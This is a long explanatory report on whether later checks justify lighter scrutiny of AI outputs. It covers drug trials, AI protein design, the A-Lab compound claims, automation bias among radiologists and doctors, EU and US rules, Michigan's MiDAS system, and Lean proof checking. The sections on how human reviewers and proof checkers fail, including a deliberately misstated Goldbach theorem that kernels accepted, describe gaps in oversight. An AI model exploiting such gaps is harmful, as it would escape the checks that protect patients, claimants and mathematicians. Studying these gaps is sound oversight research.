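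An AI system that supplies ten times as many molecules may therefore help a company no more than a modest improvement in its cell tests would. But companies seldom know how large such an improvement is. Scannell and Bosley say that most of these correlations are never measured during development, and that people in the industry may regard a change of 0.1 as small or unknowable.

Companies usually judge each stage by the next one instead. A screen on isolated proteins looks good if its choices do well in animals, even if neither result says much about patients. In Scannell and Bosley's model, the ratio of good to bad candidates changes at each stage as follows:

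ratio after the stage = ratio before × (share of good candidates that pass / share of bad candidates that pass)

Here a "good" drug candidate has to mean one that a regulator would eventually approve. If an early screen passes half of the good candidates and half of the bad ones, the ratio of good to bad stays the same, no matter how well the candidates it passes do in the next laboratory test.

Scannell and Bosley also offer a hypothesis about why screens may have got worse, though the simulation can't confirm it. A disease model that predicts well leads to good treatments, and companies then lose interest in both the model and the disease. The models still in use would tend to be the poor ones, for diseases nobody has managed to treat.

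### A reaction in one patient in 1,000

Trials are much better at detecting a drug's main effect than its rare harms. *Phase 3* trials, the last and largest before a company applies for approval, usually have 300 to 3,000 patients, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one case is:

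- 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, if 300 people take the drug.
- 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, if 3,000 people take it.

These figures are optimistic. If half of the 3,000 patients get a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the chance of seeing at least one case drops to 78%. Doctors would find two or more cases harder to dismiss than one, but even with 3,000 people on the drug, the chance of seeing that many is only about 80%.

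The formula also works only if the reaction is unusual enough for someone to recognise it. Suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.1%, again an extra risk of one in 1,000. With 1,500 people in each group, the company would expect 15 heart attacks on the placebo and 16 or 17 on the drug, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra risk, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group.

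A trial can miss 5% of drugs that don't work and close to 100% of drugs that cause a few extra heart attacks. A company that cites a later trial as a reason for needing less assurance now should say which errors the trial is big enough to find.

### Thirty-five proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory results for proteins designed with its general-purpose model GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed the shapes of small proteins, a specialised model supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose the candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, according to a Taiwanese news report by 羅 (2026), *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five target proteins in the first experiment.

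Eighteen of the 35 bound the same target, an immune protein called IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA, so a team with a new target can't count on an 11% success rate. The rate also depends on how hard the task is. When GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing small proteins that bind MDM2, 75 of 88 still bound it, but for PD-1 only eight of 59 did. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. That is a fair reason not to call GPT-6.2 the better designer, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different targets and filters.

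Because most designs fail, false positives matter here too. If the laboratory test detected every protein that binds but also gave a false signal for 2% of those that don't, about six of the 35 hits would be false, and the single TrkA hit would be the most doubtful. This error is easy to fix because repeating the test on 35 proteins costs little.

Repeating the binding test would not reveal anything it was not designed to measure. As 羅 notes, nobody has yet established whether these proteins bind only their targets, remain stable, have the intended biological effect or would be safe and effective as treatments. According to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, molecules that software predicts will bind strongly often have no effect in a living organism. They may also be toxic or fail to reach the part of the body where they are needed.

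### Past phase 1

For the drugs that do reach people, the FDA's general figures give an idea of how many survive each phase:

| Phase | People | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 25% to 30% |

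Out of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 23 get through phase 2 and six or seven get through phase 3.

Drugs discovered with AI have tended to do better than this in phase 1 (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), but the advantage might not last in later trials. Phase 1 mostly tests safety. If AI raised the number of drugs that passed it from 70 to 90, but the extra 20 didn't work, those 20 would fail phase 2 and about 23 drugs would still pass. This would be Scannell and Bosley's problem again, because the software would have become good at predicting phase 1 results without getting better at predicting the results of the final trials.

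Few results from later trials exist to settle the matter. Bilodeau reports that only a small number of AI drugs have reached clinical trials, and that Verge Genomics's candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had fully approved no drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest was zasocitinib, with an FDA decision expected in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. This record fits the conclusion that Primack and Rychlewski (2026) state in their title, *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

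Any success rate for AI drugs will be unreliable for some time because the numbers are small. Suppose ten AI drugs finish phase 2 and each has the ordinary 33% chance of passing. There is still about a 21% chance that five or more will pass, in which case a company could announce that AI drugs succeed at least half the time. Moving a borderline case like zasocitinib into or out of the group would change the rate by several percentage points.

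AI drugs face the same trials as any other drug, so this record doesn't make them dangerous to approve. It does show that a good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next, so phase 1 results do little to support a developer's request for less scrutiny before phase 2.

### Forty-one compounds

In the first two records, AI proposed something and people then measured the effects. The third differs because software also interpreted the measurements.

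The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its team, working with Google DeepMind, claimed to have made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, with a success rate of 71%. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software checked each product's X-ray pattern for the intended compound.

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, recount what happened next. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and found that none of the compounds was truly new. They traced many of the claimed discoveries to errors in the analysis. *Nature*, which had published the paper, later issued a formal correction in which the A-Lab team revised its claims.

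One of the critics' objections concerned how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Two metals may occupy separate, fixed positions or share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so software that doesn't consider the random one may mistake a well-known compound for a new one. A chemist who knows the material would immediately consider this possibility.

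The claimed rate implies about 58 attempts. If Palgrave and Schoop are right that none produced a new compound, every attempt was a failure by the standard that the team had set. The software passed 41 of these 58 failures, so the 71% that the team reported as its success rate was really the check's miss rate. (The robots may well have made the materials. A battery company that needed one of them would hardly care whether it was new.)

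The protein designs passed 11% of the time and the compounds 71%, but the 11% is better evidence. A protein either sticks to its target or doesn't, whatever GPT-6.2 predicted. At the A-Lab, a wrong assumption in the analysis could lead to a false discovery, and this happened repeatedly until outsiders looked at the data.

da Silva and colleagues also describe a mobile robot that ran thousands of experiments in 2020 to improve light-activated catalysts. Researchers set its limits and interpreted the trends, and the results were reproducible, so automation alone was not the problem at the A-Lab. But da Silva and colleagues worry that young scientists who grow up with automated laboratories may never learn to sense when a result looks wrong. The A-Lab's critics had that skill, and without it the lab's claim about the 41 compounds might still be accepted.

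### When AI takes over part of a test

Companies also want to use AI to predict results they would otherwise have to measure. A model might predict whether a molecule is toxic, so fewer animals have to receive it, or how patients would have fared on a placebo, so fewer patients have to take one.

Replacing a later test with an AI model saves resources, but the model may not catch what the old test caught, even if its average miss rate is the same. Suppose a company starts with 100 toxic molecules and an AI filter rejects 70 of them. An animal study that misses 30% of toxic molecules, independently of the filter, lets nine of the remaining 30 through to trials in people. If the company replaces the animal study with a second AI model that also misses 30% of toxic molecules, but that learned from the same data as the filter and makes the same mistakes, all 30 get through, so the second model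 misses 100% of the toxic molecules that reach it.

Animal studies are not a high standard to beat. The animal studies of the antibody in the London trial gave too little warning of the injuries that followed. A model that predicts human reactions better than monkey studies do would make trials safer. Scannell and Bosley's measure, which is how well predictions match results in people, is a sensible way to judge such a model. A model trained only to reproduce animal results can't be expected to pass that test, because at best it would correctly predict how monkeys react.

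In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, and to encourage companies to submit evidence from human cells, laboratory-grown tissue and computer models, including AI. It aimed to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let companies shorten or skip some long monkey studies for certain antibodies. Tests on human cells and tissue can reveal unexpected effects in a way that a model's prediction can't, since a cell may react to a molecule unlike any in the model's training data. That is a good reason to assess the alternatives separately and not to credit AI models with the reliability of tests on human tissue.

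An AI model that simulates a trial's comparison group may help a company estimate whether a drug works, but it doesn't help reveal rare reactions, because simulated patients don't take the drug. If 300 people take it, the chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 reaction is 26%, however accurate the model is. If the company would otherwise have given the drug to 3,000 people, using the model to justify a trial of 300 lowers that chance from 95% to 26%.

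### One pivotal trial or two

The FDA has traditionally wanted two pivotal trials before it approves a drug, although since 1997 US law has let it accept one trial with confirming evidence. It has often done so for cancers and rare diseases. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said one trial with confirming evidence would become the default.

A second trial is a replication, and Moonesinghe and colleagues show that replication makes a positive finding more likely to be true. How much it adds depends on the drugs that reach the trial. With 80% power, a 5% false-positive rate and independent trials, the figures are:

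| Share of drugs entering the trials that work | Share of approved drugs that work, after one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |

If earlier tests screen candidates well enough that half of the remaining drugs work, dropping the second trial lets through few additional ineffective drugs. It also saves some good drugs, because two trials reject 36% of the drugs that work and one trial rejects 20%. But if AI fills the pipeline with candidates that look good in every early test and then mostly fail in patients, the second trial screens out many more ineffective drugs. The confirming evidence the FDA asks for could replace some of that screening, provided it doesn't come from the same models that chose the drug.

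One trial with a stricter threshold can protect against a lucky result as well as two trials can, but it can't protect against a fault in the trial itself, such as a hospital recording side effects carelessly. A second trial helps with such faults only if its organisers do something differently. If both trials measure tumour size, for example, a drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer will pass both.

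Dropping a trial also reduces the number of people who take the drug before it goes on sale. If two trials each give the drug to 1,500 people, there is a 95% chance that a reaction that affects one in 1,000 people will appear at least once. With one trial the chance is 78%, so the first cases are more likely to appear after the drug goes on sale, in patients whose doctors have no reason to suspect it.

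## Human review, and when advice becomes a decision

For many decisions about people, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram or refuse someone a loan, the later check is a person who reads the AI's output and can overrule it. Several laws require less assurance from an AI system when it has such a reviewer. Whether that is wise depends on how often reviewers notice a wrong output. Much of the best evidence on this comes from medicine.

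### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

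| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping readers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

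An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten British cancer-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The system missed 14 of the cancers. The typical reader found 71% of those 14 when working alone, but 39% when using the AI.

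On the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Perhaps readers take a second look when the AI marks an image, but have nothing to disagree with when it doesn't. The study is small, and all the readers worked without AI first, so the order could explain some of the change.

People may be no more gullible about machines than about other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. A second doctor who reads the first doctor's conclusion before looking at the scan may therefore have much the same problem as one who reads an AI's conclusion first.

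### Advice from a chatbot

Training is the obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual reference sources and, if they chose, suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the doctors received the suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

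Doctors given the unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it arose on the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. The effect of reading a bad suggestion was probably larger than that, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

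As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we don't know whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how the doctors handled them, so the fact that newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o doesn't undermine the result.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that some doctors dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

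### When errors become rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in 100 did, because people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

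Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which mammographers missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common.

Psychologists disagree about how hard the effect is to reduce. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found it easy. They argued that many misses were hasty button presses, which people corrected when they were allowed to change their last answer. That explanation doesn't seem to fit a radiologist who never noticed a tumour. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slowing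 people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of pictures with many targets and telling the searchers how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms.

A reviewer of AI output is searching for errors, so a more accurate AI makes the target rarer. If a reviewer's miss rate followed the 2005 figures, this would happen:

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Miss rate | Wrong outputs accepted per 10,000 |
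|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

The better AI still leads to fewer accepted errors, so keeping reviewers alert is no reason to prefer a worse one. But from the first row to the last, accepted errors fall only about 12-fold, while the AI's errors fall 50-fold. A manager who measured the miss rate on a test set where half of the outputs were wrong, then applied it to the system that is wrong 1% of the time, would expect seven accepted errors per 10,000 outputs and get 30. For the same reason, the high error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment doesn't necessarily mean that they exaggerated the problem. Radiologists might catch an even smaller share of errors that they rarely see.

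A good AI can weaken its reviewer by boring them, but also by usually being right when they disagree. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets ten wrong, while the reviewer alone would get 100 wrong, independently of the AI. They will disagree 108 times, and the AI will be right in 99 of those cases. If the reviewer prevails in every disagreement, the number of errors rises from ten to 100. If the reviewer notices that the AI is usually right and sensibly starts to defer, all ten of the AI's errors get through. The reviewer is useful only if they can tell the nine disagreements where the AI is wrong from the 99 where it is right, for example because they know something about a patient that the AI doesn't.

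Deferring to an AI this way is sensible only while it keeps performing well. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a doctor, warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

### Eighty-two cancers against 93

The strongest evidence that people and AI can perform well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each image for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, images scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

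*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. By waiting for these cancers to appear, the trial could include errors that the check had let through.

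| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the interval cancers as 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, although AusDoc's headline treats the reduction as established. The trial did establish that AI support was not more than 20% worse on this measure, the margin its organisers had set. The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence of benefit, but it also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women,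 while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers could presumably have been left until the next screening without harm, and a few might never have caused illness. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. Suppose an AI system flags 90 cancers out of 100. If readers' sensitivity drops by 32 points on the ten it misses, as in Taib and colleagues' study, they miss about three more cancers. If the marks raise their sensitivity by four points on the other 90, they find 3.6 more, so they detect more cancers overall.

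The design of the MASAI process probably helped. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and most images lost only a second radiologist, the same kind of check as the first. The AI's score also directed double reading to the images most likely to show cancer. Cancers are less rare among those images, so readers should be more alert. Most importantly, the trial tested the software and the radiologists together, in ordinary clinics with real patients, so its results already include any automation bias. They apply to one AI system in one country's screening programme. England has begun a much bigger trial, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

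### Preparatory tasks in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on *high-risk* AI systems. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception is open to a system that is meant to do one of four things:

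- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter
- perform a task preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

This exception writes credit for a later check into law, since somebody else's judgement will follow a preparatory task. The company that supplies the system decides for itself whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities if they ask.

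A system that *profiles* people can never use the exception. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. Software that translates job applications for a recruiter could be exempt from the high-risk rules, but software that ranks the applicants by predicted performance could not, even if the recruiter promised to read every application. The evidence on automation bias supports this distinction, because a ranking gives the recruiter a conclusion to defer to, which a translation mostly does not.

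The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 14 will then require high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, which includes enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on roughly this problem, so awareness alone may not achieve much.

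### The score that settled a loan

A lender refused a loan to a person known in the court papers as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out OQ's credit score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

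The point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the lender's staff made the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA's score. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's reading and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor.

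The judges were concerned that applicants would be left unprotected if SCHUFA owed them no explanation of their scores. The lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, a score that lenders rely on strongly is lawful only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany had such a law.

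Article 6(3) depends largely on what a system's supplier intends it to do, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on what the recipient does with the output. The two give much the same result for credit scores, because scoring someone is profiling. They could give different results for software that summarises benefit claimants' files. The supplier could reasonably call this a preparatory task. But if busy officials stopped opening the files, leaving a disability out of the summary would in effect mean refusing the claim. The Court's approach is the better guide to how much assurance an output needs, because an error does the same harm whatever the supplier intended.

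It is harder to apply, though. A lender that follows the score 98% of the time may be deferring blindly, or it may be reviewing each case carefully and finding that the score is usually right. Only the cases where the score is wrong can show which it is doing.

### Software a clinician can second-guess

The United States gives more weight to human review for software that advises clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software is not a medical device, so it doesn't need the FDA's permission to go on sale. To be exempt, the software must work with medical information such as a patient's records, not analyse images or signals from instruments. It must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily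 on the recommendation itself.

An AI system that reads mammograms fails the condition about images even if it explains its results clearly, but a tool that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's written notes might meet all the conditions.

In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias, or over-reliance on software, is more likely when the software gives a single answer than when it lists options, and that in an emergency a clinician may lack the time to consider anything else. Software that gave one specific recommendation generally fell outside the exemption. The revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is more lenient. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.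 Scott, Prebula and Kontos, in *AI as health care*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describe the policy as relaxing oversight where clinicians can independently review the analysis, and welcome it as support for innovation.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that doctors have always consulted textbooks that contain mistakes, and no regulator approves each edition. But the exemption depends on whether a clinician *can* review the basis of a recommendation, not on how often clinicians who do so catch an error. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had about twelve minutes per case, access to other sources and no obligation to consult the AI. A developer who wants this credit could run such a trial on its own product for a small fraction of what a drug trial costs, but the exemption doesn't require one.

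### Ten days to answer

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. MiDAS compared what people had said in their benefit claims with what employers had reported, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. If the person did not reply within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they went back to work, sometimes years earlier.

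The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. The state reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In a wider count by the agency, 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which a person had played some part. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, though 44% is still unacceptably high and the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

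When software made a finding alone, the only later check was an appeal by the accused, who had 30 days to lodge one. Suppose 930 out of 1,000 findings are wrong, 20% of the accused appeal, and the judges never make a mistake. The judges will overturn 186 wrong findings and leave 744 standing. This check has a miss rate of 80% because it covers only the people who appeal. Someone who never saw the questionnaire may well not have seen the finding either, and might learn of it only when a tax refund disappeared.

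An appeal also moves the work of checking from the agency to the person harmed. If staff had been required to confirm each finding, they would have had to deal with the errors of a system that was wrong nine times in ten, and would probably have complained within weeks. Instead, MiDAS made findings automatically for almost two years. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

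### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, having a reviewer has no value in itself. Whether the reviewer is a real check depends on four conditions.

The reviewer needs time. An official who must clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a recommendation but not the documents behind it. The pressure grows as AI produces more files.

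Extra time helps reviewers little unless they also have information that the AI's answer doesn't contain. In the Brazilian pension case, a reviewer who saw only the form's answers and the refusal would have agreed with the software, but the mistake was obvious from the attached documents. The software's own explanation is a poor substitute for such information. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after the fact may not reflect how the system reached its answer, and can raise trust without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones. It might help to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's, which Sánchez favours but offers as a hypothesis.

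The third condition is *authority*. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected action goes ahead, from a gate that stops the action. Formal power to stop an output is not always enough. If an official can accept the AI's recommendation with a click but must justify every departure from it in writing, accepting is the cautious choice. Doctors have a related worry because, according to Sánchez, they may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

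Finally, somebody has to keep a *record of overruling*. Sánchez proposes using the rate at which clinicians overrule an AI as a safety indicator, but notes that nobody has validated it yet. The rate does at least limit how many errors the reviewers can have caught. If an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers overrule it 20 times, they catch at most 20 of the errors and miss at least 60%. A higher rate would not prove that they caught more errors, because they may have overruled the AI where it was right. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, the organisation has to check the outcomes of a sample of cases, including some in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

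A reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot tell alone how often a system is wrong. Clinicians at hundreds of American hospitals were reading alerts from a commercial system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers then checked it across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

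The record also has to stay current because reviewers change. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found growths in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they still did without AI. The study had no control group, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. But if a clinic had measured its doctors' skill before introducing AI, and used that figure to judge how well they would catch the AI's mistakes, it would have had good reason to measure again.

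One way to do so is to insert known errors among the real outputs, stop those errors before they can harm anyone, and tell the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Reviewers then also see errors more often and get feedback, which resembles the one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues' searchers.

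## Proof checkers and software tests as later checks

People who review AI outputs get tired, defer to a system that is usually right, and overlook errors once they become rare. Checking software has none of these problems. For mathematical proofs it is nearly perfect, but it checks only the exact statement it is given.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users produce *formal proofs*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines these as proofs checked exhaustively at the level of logical rules and the foundations of mathematics. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

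An author writes a proof in Lean, usually with the help of programs that fill in routine steps, and Lean expands it into a complete chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the chain and accepts the theorem only if every step obeys the rules. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the software that builds the chain as "untrusted by design". If that software makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

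The author can therefore be anybody, including an AI system. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says that mathematicians like Lean because it lets them work with people they have never met. If a check misses some errors, the system's error rate still affects how far anyone should trust what passes. If the check misses none, nothing that passes is wrong, even if the system fails 999 times in 1,000. Those failures use computing time, but the check rejects them.

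Proof checking is the strongest case for lighter scrutiny of a source, and AI has greatly reduced the work needed to use it. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Proving the wrong thing

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An author who tried to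 prove it would fail, and would probably find the mistake.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker then accepts the proof. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately put such a mistake into a statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a subtraction of this kind, and the primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the right sum only for 6.

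The six kernels made no mistake, and a seventh would have accepted the proof too. Someone who knew how Lean handles subtraction could have found the fault by reading the statement.

Reading the statement usually takes an expert little time, but some statements depend on many definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

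The author thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is reasonable for a theorem that states a complete list, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap and make the theorem false. Such evidence would not help with Karazoupis's version of Goldbach, which was easy to prove because it was wrong.

### The 722 manuscripts

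On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

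That supports the case for proof checkers, but only weakly, because the same error invalidated all three papers and 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to trust the formal proofs.

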